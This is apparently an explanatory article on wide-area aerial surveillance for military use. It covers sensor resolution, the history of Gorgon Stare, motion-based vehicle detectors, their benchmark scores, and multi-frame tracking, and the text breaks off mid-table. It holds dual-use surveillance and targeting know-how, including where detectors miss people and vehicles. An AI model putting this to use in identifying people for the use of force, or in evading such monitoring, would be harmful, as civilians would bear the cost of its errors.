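# Wide-area motion imagery and automated detection: how software selects the people and vehicles that analysts see

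## What wide-area motion imagery is and why software screens it

Wide-area motion imagery (WAMI) is a form of aerial surveillance in which an aircraft circles a place for hours and photographs all of it, usually between one and a dozen times a second. Each image covers an area kilometres across in enough detail to follow vehicles and sometimes people on foot. Armed forces, the main users, fly the sensors on crewed aircraft, drones and tethered balloons to protect bases, watch roads and borders, and find the people who plant roadside bombs. The same equipment can also be used for police work, traffic studies and disaster relief.

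The cameras produce far more imagery than people can look at, so software goes through it first. The software detects things that move, links the detections over time and marks some of them for attention. Analysts mostly start from that selection. Its quality matters most when the resulting picture helps a commander decide whether to use force.

### One image from many cameras

No single camera chip has enough pixels to cover a city, so designers aim many cameras at neighbouring, slightly overlapping patches of ground, and software joins the frames into one mosaic. The software then fits the mosaic to a map so that every pixel has a ground position. Because the aircraft keeps moving, the software must repeat this for every frame. When it fails to join the images, part of the city is missing from the mosaic. Early testers of Gorgon Stare, the US Air Force's main wide-area system, saw such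 a gap as a large black triangle drifting through the picture.

The width of ground that one pixel covers is the *ground sample distance*. It ties area to detail by simple arithmetic:

area covered = number of pixels × (ground sample distance)²

Halving the ground sample distance, the width of ground each pixel covers, takes four times the pixels or leaves a quarter of the area. ARGUS-IS, a sensor that the US defence research agency DARPA commissioned in 2007, has 368 five-megapixel phone-camera chips, or about 1.8 billion pixels. When its image covers 100 square kilometres, each pixel spans about 24 centimetres; at 40 square kilometres, each spans about 15. Published coverage figures for ARGUS-IS range from 39 to 100 square kilometres, perhaps because the crew can choose how much ground to cover. Sierra Nevada Corporation, which builds Gorgon Stare, describes the same trade-off, in which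 flying lower on a smaller orbit gives a sharper image but covers less ground.

Wide-area motion imagery commonly has a resolution of half a metre per pixel, so a car covers roughly 30 pixels and a person seen from above covers one or two.

Frame rate is the third quantity. At twelve frames a second, a 1.8-billion-pixel image produces some 22 billion pixels every second, about 350 times the rate of high-definition television. Equipment on the aircraft has to process, store or transmit all of them, so a designer who wants more area or detail often accepts fewer frames. At one frame a second, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves 14 metres between frames, about three car lengths, and in traffic it may be hard to tell which car is which.

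*Full-motion video*, the ordinary video from a drone's narrow-view camera, by contrast shows one place smoothly and in close detail, but nothing around it. Crews have compared it to looking through a soda straw. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*, the Reaper's standard sensor turret combines infrared and daylight cameras with a laser designator, which marks a target for a weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported around 2010 that the turret supplied a single stream of images, while the first Gorgon Stare pods could supply ten at once and the Air Force expected thirty from the next version. A wide-area sensor can show that a vehicle left a certain house, but analysts need the close-up camera to see who got out of the vehicle and what they carried.

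### From Sonoma to Gorgon Stare

The first system came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, where engineers in the early 2000s wanted to monitor the spread of nuclear weapons. The laboratory's technical report *Sonoma Persistent Surveillance System* describes live imagery of a small city, sharp enough to track 8,000 moving objects. Tracking individual people required higher resolution over a smaller area. The report's summary reads partly as a sales pitch, with a promised price one-tenth of the usual. It presents the 8,000 as the system's capacity and gives no figure for how many of those objects the system would track correctly.

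The US Defense Department took over the technology in 2005. A year later the Army sent it to Iraq under the name Constant Hawk to help against ambushes and roadside bombs. The 1,500-pound system flew on twin-engined turboprops. The Marine Corps followed in 2007 with an upgrade called Angel Fire.

Gorgon Stare moved wide-area imaging onto the Reaper drone. The first version, which covered about 16 square kilometres, reached the field in March 2011 after an unfavourable test report. Defense Daily's *Air Force Defends Gorgon Stare Surveillance Pod* reported that the leaked test document judged the pod neither operationally effective nor suitable for Afghanistan and listed 13 shortfalls. The Air Force replied that it had since revised the document to include fixes. The US Air Force's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2011), a budget document, records that the service ended its formal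 programme for wide-area surveillance and moved funds to additional Gorgon Stare pods, which it was buying under a quick-reaction arrangement for wartime needs.

The second version, Increment 2, entered service in 2014 with the ARGUS-IS camera array. In a release quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the maker said it would cover four times the area at twice the resolution. The areas usually published, 16 square kilometres for the first version and 100 for the second, imply a sixfold gain. Such figures are best read as round numbers that depend on altitude.

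| System | Pixels | Area | Ground per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant Hawk, first version | 66 million | 25 km² | about 62 cm |
| Kestrel Block II, for tethered balloons | 440 million | 113 km² | about 51 cm |
| Gorgon Stare Increment 2 (ARGUS-IS) | 1.8 billion | 100 km² | about 24 cm |

The figures in the last column come from simple division and make the sensors look slightly better than they are, because they ignore the overlap between cameras and the slanted view towards the edges. Frame rates are published less consistently than pixel counts, but these systems generally capture at least one frame a second.

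### What is flying now

SNC now says Gorgon Stare has 8.1 billion pixels in visible light and 180 million in infrared, and has flown more than 100,000 combat hours. If both arrays cover the same ground, each infrared pixel is nearly seven times as wide as a visible-light one, so night images are much less detailed. Using both arrays still helps during the day, because infrared can keep a vehicle visible as it drives through deep shadow.

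In 2021 the company began a redesign that fits the whole system into one pod for the Reaper's current model, with a smaller ground station. It is hard to establish whether that pod is in service in 2026, because SNC's description still refers to 2023 as the future and public funding records are older. The US Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) shows that Congress added $15 million for Gorgon Stare in fiscal 2018 and $10 million in 2019.

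The aircraft itself is in shorter supply. The Air Force had planned to keep 140 Reapers through 2035, but after losses over Yemen and Iran the fleet was down to about 135 in 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *To Replace Lost MQ-9s, USAF Eyes Next-Gen Reaper*. A wide-area sensor has to circle in view of its subject for hours, which leaves it vulnerable when the other side has anti-aircraft missiles. Air Force colonel Brandon Baker anticipated something like this when Increment 2 was new. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorgon Stare, Sentinel, and MQ-X* quotes him as saying that the system "solved a unique problem" in Afghanistan, and adds that it might not suit the service's future needs more broadly.

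Elsewhere, the sensors have shrunk. Peck (2017), in *WAMI sensor tested on drone*, reported the first flight of one in a small drone's payload bay. BlackKite-I, an infrared sensor from the Virginia company Logos Technologies, weighs 26 pounds and covers a city-sized area, according to Shephard Media's *Logos Technologies announces successful WAMI sensor test*. The US Navy paid for a military version, Cardcounter, and Navy SBIR, the service's small-business research programme, lists development contracts running until 2024. The American arm of the Israeli firm Elbit Systems bought Logos in November 2022 (Selinger, 2022). Another Israeli company, Aeronautics, has worked with an American partner on a sensor for its own drones, and the Turkish firm ESEN also markets a sensor. There is little public evidence of new orders for any of these sensors in 2025 and 2026.

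### Rewinding and watching live

Forensic use starts from a past event, such as a bomb going off at a crossroads. An analyst opens the archived footage of that spot and runs it backwards until it shows someone digging, then follows that person's car back to the house it came from and forward to wherever it went next. Accounts of Constant Hawk credit it with a sharp fall in roadside bombs in Iraq, though much else changed there in the same years. How far back an analyst can look depends on how long the system keeps its recordings. The first Gorgon Stare stored them for up to 30 days. Cardcounter's onboard processor holds six hours or more, which is enough to trace a bomb laid that morning but not one laid last week, unless a ground archive has a copy.

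Live use means watching events as they happen. SNC describes three levels of live view: the whole scene, several streams cut from it, and a few streams at the best resolution. Some systems also let a user draw a "watchbox" on the map and get an alert when anything moves inside it.

Live monitoring needs software more than the investigation of a past attack does. An investigator knows where and when the explosion happened and, with patience, can do much of the remaining work by hand. Someone watching live usually has no such starting point, and the relevant activity could be anywhere in the frame.

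### Why people cannot watch it all

Take Gorgon Stare Increment 2 at 100 square kilometres. A high-definition screen has about 2 million pixels, so at full detail it shows roughly 0.115 square kilometres, a rectangle about 450 metres by 250. Divide the area covered by the area one analyst can watch:

100 ÷ 0.115 ≈ 870 analysts

That is for one aircraft at one moment. With three eight-hour shifts it comes to about 2,600 people a day.

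The assumption of one screen per analyst is debatable, but even if each analyst watched a full square kilometre, covering the scene would still take 100 people at a time and 300 a day. To fit a square kilometre on one screen, the display would also have to shrink the image until each pixel spanned about 70 centimetres, making a person on foot smaller than a pixel. Even thirty live streams, each filling a screen at full detail, would show only about 3.5 percent of the scene, so a person or a program has to choose which parts to show.

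### Detections, thresholds and two kinds of error

A *detection* is a software report that an object is at a given place in a given frame. A *track* is a series of detections that the software attributes to the same object over time. An *alert* is a detection or track that the software marks for human attention.

In each case, the software gives every candidate a score and reports only those above a *threshold*, which somebody has to set. Two measures describe the result. *Precision* is the share of the software's reports that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the real objects that it reports.

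Suppose 100 vehicles are moving in a scene. With a high threshold, the software makes 80 reports, of which 72 are vehicles and 8 are swaying trees or glints off a roof. Precision is 72 out of 80 reports, or 90 percent, and recall is 72 out of 100 vehicles, or 72 percent. With a lower threshold, the software makes 150 reports, 90 of them vehicles, so recall rises to 90 percent and precision falls to 60 percent. Unless the software or the imagery improves, raising one usually lowers the other.

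An analyst can see a false report on the screen and dismiss it, but the 28 vehicles that the high threshold missed never appear there. Missed vehicles are also harder to measure. Anyone can estimate precision by checking a sample of the reports, but measuring recall requires someone to search the original imagery for everything the software should have found.

Useful alerts are even harder to produce when targets are rare. If one of Sonoma's 8,000 moving objects were a car carrying someone on the way to plant a bomb, a rule that flagged the car and wrongly flagged just 1 percent of everything else would produce 81 alerts, only one of them real. Its recall would be perfect, but its precision would be just over 1 percent. An analyst who had dismissed fifty alerts in a row might reasonably want the threshold raised.

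### From the ground to the screen

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole sequence in an invented scenario, in which a wide-area sensor flies over a military camp and an officer watches the results. Anneken and colleagues work for the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB.

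The software first looks for motion, because the objects are too small to recognise by their appearance. It can estimate only a rough class from their size, such as vehicle or person. It links the detections into tracks and tries to keep following a vehicle that stops at a traffic light. Another program then compares each track with forbidden zones around the camp and the usual pattern of movement there, and raises alerts for tracks that stand out. It raises two, for a fast vehicle to the south and a group of people on foot to the east. The software classifies the group as people with high confidence, but scores "playing" and "running" about equally, with "digging" slightly lower. The officer calls up two close-up cameras, which turn to the right spots automatically. The group is children playing. The vehicle is a truck carrying armed people, and it has just turned towards the camp. The officer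 decides how to respond after seeing the software's suggestions.

It is a favourable design sketch, since both events pass every stage. The software might never form a track for someone lying still or walking under trees, and the officer would then have no alert to question. The designers' proposed log of every report and click would have no entry for that person either.

Real products follow much the same order. The sensor that Aeronautics planned would detect a change, alert the operator and pass the target to a close-up camera, according to Shephard Media's *Israeli-US project will develop persistent surveillance sensor for UAVs*. Gorgon Stare can also work in the reverse order, which SNC calls "tip and cue". A message from another sensor automatically opens a live wide-area stream over the reported location. Software also filters the imagery at two more points before analysts see it.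 Onboard computers select what to send because the data link is usually too narrow for the full image, and on the ground some US analysts work through Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to such imagery.

The officer at the imaginary camp does three jobs that armed forces often divide among different people. An *analyst* interprets the imagery, often far from the aircraft; Gorgon Stare's ground station feeds the Air Force's intelligence network for this purpose. An *operator* controls the aircraft or its sensor. A Reaper has two operators, a pilot and a sensor operator, at a ground control station. A *commander* authorises force, often based on information from the analyst and operator.

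## How moving people and vehicles are detected

In the camp scenario, the software found the truck and the children because they were moving. Most published detectors for wide-area imagery also rely on motion. They line up successive images of the same ground, estimate what the ground looks like when empty, and report the places that differ from the estimate. However, many other things also change between two aerial images, and some vehicles cause very little change.

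### Lining up the images

Neighbouring cameras in a wide-area sensor differ slightly in brightness, so the mosaic has visible seams where their images meet. As the aircraft circles, these seams sweep across the ground and look like moving objects. A single camera's image can also brighten or darken suddenly between frames. *Detecting and Tracking Small Moving Objects in Wide Area Motion Imagery* (Zhou and Maskell, 2019) describes both problems in a widely used test recording. Zhou and Maskell, University of Liverpool engineers whose work was funded by the British defence laboratory DSTL, evened out the jumps in brightness with a smoothing filter. They judged that it removed false alarms while losing few real detections.

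The next step, *registration*, aligns each frame with the one before. The usual method finds distinctive points in both frames, such as roof corners and road markings, and matches them. The software discards matches that are inconsistent with the rest and uses the others to calculate a *homography*, a grid of nine numbers that converts any position in the old frame into a position in the new one. This works well when the points are spread across the image, but the alignment can go wrong when they are clustered in one part. Another method adjusts the alignment to minimize the total difference in brightness between the two frames. It is slower and usually more accurate, but it can fail if the frames start far apart.

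A small error in aligning the frames can create a large false change in brightness. Suppose a white lane marking has a brightness of 200 and the asphalt beside it 100. If the frames are misaligned by one pixel, the software finds a change of 100 along the whole edge of the marking, which is more than many cars produce.

### Buildings that seem to move

A homography treats the ground as flat. It can line up the streets, but tall buildings lean away from the camera in an aerial photograph, and the direction of the lean turns as the aircraft circles. In the registered images the streets stay still and the roofs slide. This apparent motion is *parallax*, and its speed follows from simple geometry:

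apparent speed of a roof = aircraft speed × building height ÷ (aircraft altitude − building height)

Seen from an aircraft flying at 70 metres a second and a height of 1,500 metres, the roof of a 60-metre building appears to move across the map at 70 × 60 ÷ 1,440, or about 2.9 metres a second. That is roughly 10 kilometres an hour, faster than a person walks and about as fast as a car in a queue, so software cannot use speed to rule out roofs. From the same aircraft, the roofs of four-metre houses in a village would appear to move at less than 0.2 metres a second.

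In *Spatial Pyramid Context-Aware Moving Object Detection and Tracking for Full Motion Video*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Missouri, Poostchi (2017) measured the effect over downtown Albuquerque, where the aircraft circled at about that height. When Poostchi subtracted an estimated background from each frame, about 90 percent of the apparent motion came from tall structures. The software found 80 percent of the moving vehicles, but only 13 percent of its reports were correct. For every 100 moving vehicles, it made about 80 correct reports and 540 false ones.

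Poostchi then built a 3D model of the city from the same images and used it to mask everything more than 20 metres high. Precision rose to 84 percent and recall fell to 75 percent. For every 100 vehicles, the mask removed more than 500 false reports and five correct ones. Vehicles close to tall buildings were most at risk of being masked, because the mask's coarse edge could cover part of the street. A mask like this also excludes anyone standing on a high roof. The test used only about 50 seconds of video of a square area half a kilometre across, but the effect is so large that a similar result seems likely in other city centres.

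Lawrence Livermore handled parallax more thoroughly in Persistics, its software for processing imagery from Constant Hawk and later sensors. *From Video to Knowledge*, a 2011 article in the laboratory's own magazine, STR, describes how Persistics matches two images pixel by pixel instead of applying one transformation to the whole scene. As the aircraft repeats its circuit, the software builds up a straight-down view in which buildings stay in place. In the magazine's example, ordinary registration picks out buildings as well as vehicles, while Persistics picks out only the vehicles. The article gives no error rates, and it lists glinting sunlight among the remaining causes of false tracks.

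### Subtracting the background

Once the frames are in line, the simplest way to find movement is to subtract one frame from the next. A car then shows up twice, at the place it left and the place it reached. Many systems avoid this by estimating an empty background first. For each point on the ground they take the *median*, or middle value, of its brightness in the last few frames. If a car covered the point in only one of those frames, the median is still the brightness of the road. Zhou and Maskell use this rule:

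B = median(I₁, I₂, …, I_L)

report a change if |I − B| > τ

Here, I is the point's brightness in the current frame, I₁ to I_L are its brightness in the previous L frames, and τ (tau) is the threshold.

In this example, five neighbouring points on a road are labelled A to E. Detection uses three earlier frames and a threshold of 8, the settings that Zhou and Maskell chose for full mosaics. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 255 for white. A light-coloured car with a brightness of 180 moves from A to D, one point per frame. A second car, with a brightness of about 150, is parked at E.

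| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three frames ago | 180 | 101 | 100 | 99 | 150 |
| Two frames ago | 100 | 180 | 101 | 100 | 151 |
| One frame ago | 101 | 100 | 180 | 98 | 150 |
| Median background | 101 | 101 | 101 | 99 | 150 |
| Current frame | 99 | 101 | 100 | 180 | 150 |
| Difference | 2 | 0 | 1 | 81 | 0 |

Only the difference at D exceeds the threshold, so the software reports one moving object. Subtracting just the previous frame would have given changes of 80 at C and 82 at D, and the software would have reported the same car twice.

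The parked car at E has become part of the background, and the moving car will too if it stops at D. Two frames later, or 1.6 seconds at 1.25 frames a second, two of the last three values at D are 180, so the median is 180 and the software no longer detects the car. When the car drives off, the bare road differs from the median by about 80, and the software reports a vehicle where there is none.

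Using more frames keeps a stopping car detectable for longer. It also adds parallax and registration error, because the oldest frames were taken from further back along the aircraft's circular path. Poostchi used 17 frames, including eight from after the moment being analysed, so a live system using this method at four frames a second would run two seconds late.

The software can also miss vehicles that contrast little with the background. If the car at D had a brightness of 105, it would differ from the background by 6 and the software would not report it. A threshold of 5, which Zhou and Maskell used on smaller crops, would catch the car, but also any patch of road that brightened by 6 for some other reason. Zhou and Maskell found that the subtraction step was the main cause of missed vehicles, for instance when a vehicle moved slowly and looked much like the road. A dark car in a building's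 shadow is hard to detect, and even a person may struggle to see it.

### From changed pixels to objects

The subtraction produces a map of changed pixels. The software joins touching pixels into blobs and deletes blobs that are too small. Zhou and Maskell's clean-up step removes any blob that cannot hold a square of three by three pixels. Each pixel in their imagery covers half a metre, so the square is 1.5 metres wide. This step keeps cars but removes people on foot, who are perhaps half a metre across from above, unless a long shadow enlarges the blob.

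Discarding small blobs is reasonable for a vehicle detector, because noise also comes in small blobs, but it makes the method unsuitable for finding people. Chen and Medioni (2016), in *Exploring Local Context for Multi-target Tracking in Wide Area Aerial Surveillance*, assume that vehicles are the only moving targets, since pedestrians in such imagery are "nearly invisible even for human beings".

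Sharper sensors capture people in more pixels. At 15 centimetres per pixel, the finest figure given for ARGUS-IS, a person seen from above covers about ten. But people walk slowly enough that, at twelve frames a second, they move only about 12 centimetres between frames and cover the same spot for roughly four frames. A three-frame median would therefore absorb most of the body into the background. The software would need a background that spans seconds, which would add parallax. Someone digging a hole would be harder still to detect this way, because they hardly move.

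One vehicle can break into several blobs, and two cars in heavy traffic can merge into one. Widening the blobs to mend the breaks causes more merging. A car's shadow moves with it and can join the car in a single, larger blob. These errors can distort the count and also cause the software to misclassify objects, because it estimates an object's class mostly from its size.

### Why most detectors depend on motion

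Detectors for ordinary photographs recognise objects by their shape, texture and colour, and need only one image. In *ClusterNet*, LaLonde, Zhang and Shah (2017) tested whether this approach works on aerial imagery. The three University of Central Florida researchers, with funding from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, trained many versions of Faster R-CNN, then a standard detection network. They cut the imagery into small tiles to suit the network and adjusted the network to detect car-sized objects. It still failed, which was consistent with earlier researchers' reports.

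In one wide-area recording, a typical vehicle covers 9 by 18 pixels in a frame of more than 315 million, or about one part in two million. The images are grey and often blurred, and silver cars match the road. The camera's exposure can change so much between frames that the same car looks different a second later. Zhou and Maskell used a half-size version of the same recording, in which vehicles are often smaller than 10 by 10 pixels. At that size, movement between frames is the main thing that distinguishes a car from many other small rectangles in a town.

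### Networks that take several frames at once

LaLonde and colleagues gave a neural network three or five consecutive frames at once so that it could learn from both the appearance and the movement of vehicles. Their system works in two stages. ClusterNet greatly shrinks the large frames and scores each region for the presence of vehicles, whether one or several hundred. FoveaNet then processes the regions that score above a threshold, at close to full resolution, and produces a *heat map*, an image whose bright spots mark the centres of vehicles. The system never computes a background image, so stopped cars cannot be absorbed into one.

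Skipping regions saves time at the risk of losing vehicles. LaLonde and colleagues measured this with the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high. With a low threshold, ClusterNet made processing 2 or 3 percent faster and F1 stayed the same. Raising the threshold until processing was 30 percent faster lowered F1 by up to 8 percent.

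Zhou and Maskell kept background subtraction and added networks after it. They set the subtraction threshold low, which produced many false alarms, and trained a small network to reject them. For each candidate, the network takes a window of 21 by 21 pixels from the current frame and from each of the three frames before it. A car produces a recognisable sequence, such as empty road followed by a car, but a kerb detected because the frames were badly aligned usually does not. Where several cars may have merged into one detection, another network takes a larger window and marks the centre of each car.

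The vehicle examples used to train the filter all came from candidates that the subtraction step had proposed, so faint and partly hidden vehicles were missing from the training data. The filter can also only reject candidates, so it cannot recover a vehicle that subtraction misses.

Motorcu, Ates and colleagues (2021) dropped background subtraction in *HM-Net*, a network that takes the current frame, the previous frame and its own previous heat map. In early trials, a false detection in one frame produced more around it in the next, and within several frames clusters of them could fill a significant part of the image. The team therefore filtered each heat map before reusing it, removing weak peaks, strengthening strong ones, and keeping middling ones for the next frame without counting them as detections. In training, they also added fake detections to the heat map so that the network would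 learn to discard them. HM-Net ran about seven times as fast as Zhou and Maskell's method on the same graphics card.

*Exploiting Temporal Context for Tiny Object Detection* (Corsel, 2023) describes a simpler way to give a detector information about motion. Three frames replace the red, green and blue channels of a single image, which the detector then processes.

### What the WPAFB scores measure

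ClusterNet, HM-Net and the Liverpool detector were all tested on the same recording, WPAFB 2009, released by the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It shows Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio and the streets around it. Six cameras took about 1.25 frames a second, and the recording's 1,025 frames cover just under 14 minutes. Zhou and Maskell put the area at around 35 square kilometres and LaLonde and colleagues at over 19, possibly because they treated the blank margins of the mosaic differently. People marked the centres of the vehicles by hand in every frame, making about 2.3 million marks. A detection counts as correct if it falls within about five metres of a mark.

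The table gives F1 scores for detecting moving vehicles in six numbered crops of this recording. The scores come from LaLonde and colleagues, Zhou and Maskell, and Motorcu and colleagues. The first row shows the scores for a median-background method that Reilly and colleagues published in 2010.

| Detector | 01 | 02 | 03 | 34 | 40 | 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median background (2010) | 0.850 | 0.876 | 0.889 | 0.826 | 0.817 | 0.799 |
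| ClusterNet and FoveaNet (2017) | 0.947 | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.933 | 0.983 | 0.928 |
| Subtraction plus networks (2019) | 0.935 | 0.947 | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.935 | 0.934 |
| HM-Net (2021) | 0.952 | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.973 | 0.953 | 0.950 |

Adding neural networks produces a large and consistent gain. The differences among the three newer systems are less meaningful because earlier papers did not say exactly where their image crops lay, so Zhou and Maskell had to approximate them. Motorcu and colleagues also retrained CenterTrack, a tracker for ordinary video that uses two frames and its previous heat map, and it scored between 0.938 and 0.967. Using more than one frame seems to matter more than the details of the design.

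HM-Net's precision ranges from 98 to 99 percent across the crops, and its recall from 92 to 96 percent. Zhou and Maskell report 93 to 96 percent for both measures on the crops, but they also ran their detector on the whole mosaic, which is closer to real use. They had to raise the subtraction threshold there because of noise, and recall fell to 89 percent while precision stayed at 94 percent. An average test frame contains about 900 moving vehicles, so the detector finds about 800, misses about 100 and makes about 50 false reports. In crop 03, some of the detections counted as false were real moving objects other than vehicles, which nobody had marked.

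The five-metre allowance also makes some detectors look more accurate than they would under a stricter limit. When Motorcu and colleagues halved it, the average precision of Zhou and Maskell's detector, a summary of accuracy across all thresholds, fell from 86–91 percent to 50–64 percent. HM-Net's stayed above 90 percent. In dense traffic, an error of a few metres can place a detection on the wrong car.

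A bigger problem is that before scoring, Zhou and Maskell deleted every mark that had moved less than 0.8 metres since the previous frame, which is about walking pace. This cut the marks in the test footage by 60 percent, from 1,145,779 to 460,386. If their detector finds none of the deleted vehicles, its 89 percent recall amounts to about 36 percent of all the marked ones. The deletion is fair in a test of moving-object detection, and LaLonde and colleagues used a similar rule for most of their crops, but it means the 89 percent does not measure the share of all vehicles in the scene that the detector finds.

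LaLonde and colleagues included slow and stopped vehicles in one additional crop, number 42. Their system scored 0.927 there, against 0.631 for an earlier method that relied on tracking to follow vehicles through stops. This is good evidence that a network given several frames can find a stationary car, though it comes from a single small area. HM-Net has a separate category for stationary vehicles, but its published scores cover only moving ones.

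It is also hard to know how well these scores would carry over to another place, because the test footage shows the same town from the same flight as the training footage. Zhou and Maskell trained on 300 frames and tested on other frames of the same roads. They list trying their networks on other wide-area recordings as future work. LaLonde and colleagues trained and tested on different crops, but the crops may overlap. Motorcu and colleagues' coordinates put crop 01 entirely inside crop 40, and about a third of crop 40 inside crop 41. If LaLonde and colleagues used the same coordinates, the network they tested on crop 40 had trained on part of it.

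For people on foot, the dataset gives no recall figure at all, because its marks cover only vehicles.

### Dark cars and unfamiliar footage

Some satellites can film one place for half a minute at just under a metre per pixel, so cars look even smaller than in most aerial imagery. In *SDM-Car*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) noticed that two existing datasets of satellite video mostly marked bright vehicles and often left dark ones unmarked. Scoring a detector against such labels counts finding an unmarked dark car as a false alarm and doesn't penalise missing it. They made a new dataset, also called SDM-Car, from 99 videos by the Chinese satellite Luojia 3-01. It has nearly 1.5 million labels and includes many dark vehicles.

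Zhang and colleagues then tested detectors trained on VISO, one of the older datasets, on SDM-Car. DSFNet, a network that uses both appearance and motion, had found 75 percent of the marked vehicles on VISO but found only 54 percent on SDM-Car, and its precision fell from 88 to 64 percent. Retraining it on SDM-Car brought its recall back up to 71 percent and its precision to 88 percent. Three older background-subtraction methods, which do not learn from marked examples, lost only 3 to 7 percentage points of recall between VISO and SDM-Car, but their precision was below 60 percent on both datasets.

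Dark cars probably don't explain the whole drop, since the two datasets also come from different satellites with different resolutions and frame rates. The size of the drop may matter more than its cause to someone who wants to use a detector in a new country. A network that scores well in Ohio could see its score fall as much elsewhere, and the WPAFB results cannot rule that out.

Work on satellite video has continued in 2026. *DeTracker* (2026) covers detecting and tracking vehicles in unstabilised footage, and *Learn Temporal Consistency For Robust Satellite Video Detector* (2026) uses consistency over time to make detection more robust. The best WPAFB scores above are about five years old and may not reflect what current systems can do.

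Better cameras may improve detection as much as better networks do. Sommer (2021), in *Appearance and Motion Based Persistent Multiple Object Tracking*, recorded wide-area imagery with a modern industrial camera and found it sharp enough for a network to recognise vehicles by their appearance. Motion detection then found the vehicles that the network missed in shadow or behind partial cover. Using both methods kept recall high even for slow and stopping vehicles, although the test used Sommer's own recordings. SPIE's *Vehicle-tracking in wide-area motion imagery from an airborne platform* describes another system that starts with a static vehicle detector, in imagery where every vehicle is clearly visible.

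Vehicle detection from traffic-monitoring drones, which carry ordinary cameras, already relies heavily on appearance. *A Review of Vision-based Vehicle Detection for UAV-based Traffic Monitoring* (Ye and Kyrkou, 2026) describes many networks that can detect vehicles from a single frame. Small vehicles are hard to detect even in drone images. One remedy is to cut each image into overlapping tiles and process every tile at full detail, which improved average precision by up to 14.5 percent on aerial test images.

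## How detections become tracks and alerts

A detector produces a list of positions for each frame. In the full Wright-Patterson test footage, that list has about 850 entries, including false detections, and nothing links them to the entries from the previous frame. A tracker must determine which positions across frames belong to the same vehicle.

The vehicles' appearance is little help, because they cover few pixels and look alike. *Vehicle Tracking in Wide Area Motion Imagery via Stochastic Progressive Association Across Multiple Frames* (Elliethy and Sharma, 2017) therefore represents each vehicle by its position alone. Chen and Medioni point out that at one or two frames a second, the tracker also has to search a large area for each vehicle. In traffic, that area will contain other cars.

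### Predict, compare, choose

Most trackers repeat three steps for each new frame. They first predict where every tracked vehicle should be, usually by assuming that it keeps its speed and direction:

predicted position = last position + velocity × time between frames

They then give every possible match between a track and a new detection a penalty that increases with the distance between the detection and the predicted position. Finally, they choose the set of matches with the lowest total penalty, assigning no detection to more than one track.

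For example, two cars might approach each other on a straight two-way street, filmed at one frame a second. Car A drives east and car B drives west, both at 10 metres a second. In the first frame, A is at 0 metres along the street and B is at 36. In the second, A is at 10 and B is at 26. The third frame has detections at 15 and 21 metres, which the tracker has to match to the cars. It predicts that A will be at 20 and B at 16.

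| Possible matching | Total distance from last positions | Total distance from predictions |
|---|---|---|
| A is at 21, B is at 15 (the cars have passed) | 11 + 11 = 22 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| A is at 15, B is at 21 (they have not) | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

Using the predictions, the tracker correctly chooses the first row. If it just matched each car to the nearest detection, it would choose the second row and swap the cars.

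Detections are slightly inaccurate, so the tracker doesn't move A all the way to 21. Many trackers use a *Kalman filter*, a standard method that blends the prediction with the detection:

new estimate = prediction + K × (detection − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when the prediction is less certain. If K is 0.6, the new estimate for A is 20 + 0.6 × 1, or 20.6 metres.

The tracker must also be able to reject every candidate, since the detector may have missed the car. It draws a *gate* around each prediction and ignores detections outside it. The tracker in *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) sets the gate at twice the prediction's uncertainty, so if the uncertainty is 4 metres, it accepts detections up to 8 metres away. When it finds none inside the gate, it carries the prediction forward and the uncertainty grows,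 so the next gate is wider. Once the uncertainty passes a fixed limit, the track ends.

### How identities swap and tracks break

Suppose the two cars are 30 metres apart, with A at 10 metres and B at 40, when they drive under some trees. The detector misses both in the next frame. One second later it finds cars at 20 and 30 metres. The tracker had predicted A at 30 and B at 20, which fits the detections exactly if the cars have passed each other, so it labels the car at 30 metres A and the car at 20 metres B.

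In fact, both drivers braked for someone crossing the road and stopped after 10 metres, so car A is at 20 and car B is at 30. The correct matching would have cost 20. This error is called an *identity switch*, and later frames may never correct it. When the cars drive on, the track that began with A follows B back the way A came. On the map, both cars appear to have turned round in the middle of the street, a movement that might set off an alert.

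The tracker can also lose a car that turns sharply and leaves its gate, or one that waits at a junction until the detector treats it as part of the background. When the car is detected again, it gets a new track with a new number, and the software no longer connects it to the place it came from. Engineers call this *fragmentation*. A wider gate or a longer wait before ending the track would prevent some of these breaks, but the tracker would also follow the wrong car more often.

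Looking at more frames together helps catch wrong matches, because they often imply an odd movement a few seconds later. But the number of possible tracks grows exponentially with the number of frames. With 100 detections in every frame, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, ways to draw a single five-frame track. Elliethy and Sharma kept this manageable by starting with windows of three frames, keeping most of the matches that looked reliable, and reconsidering the rest in progressively longer windows. They penalized a track for irregular motion and for each frame in which the vehicle was missing. They also penalized it when the vehicle strayed from the road or drove against the permitted direction on a street map.

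Using the map removes many absurd matches, but it assumes that people drive normally. A car going the wrong way down a one-way street would score so badly that the tracker would probably break its track or assign part of it to another car. Tracking is therefore likely to be least reliable for some of the drivers an alert system should find.

### How often trackers lose a vehicle

Elliethy and Sharma tested their method on three short sequences, two from the Wright-Patterson recording and one from Rochester, New York. Each has 60 frames, which is 48 seconds for the Wright-Patterson footage. They compared it with an older tracker that matches each frame only to the next. The table gives the results for the version of their method that made fewer identity switches. A vehicle counts as mostly tracked if the software's tracks cover more than 80 percent of its marked positions, even if those tracks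 have different identities.

| Sequence | Vehicles | Switches, frame by frame | Switches, many frames | Mostly tracked, many frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way roads with bridges and trees | 139 | 292 | 82 | 80 |
| Two-way roads, clear view | 102 | 311 | 60 | 97 |
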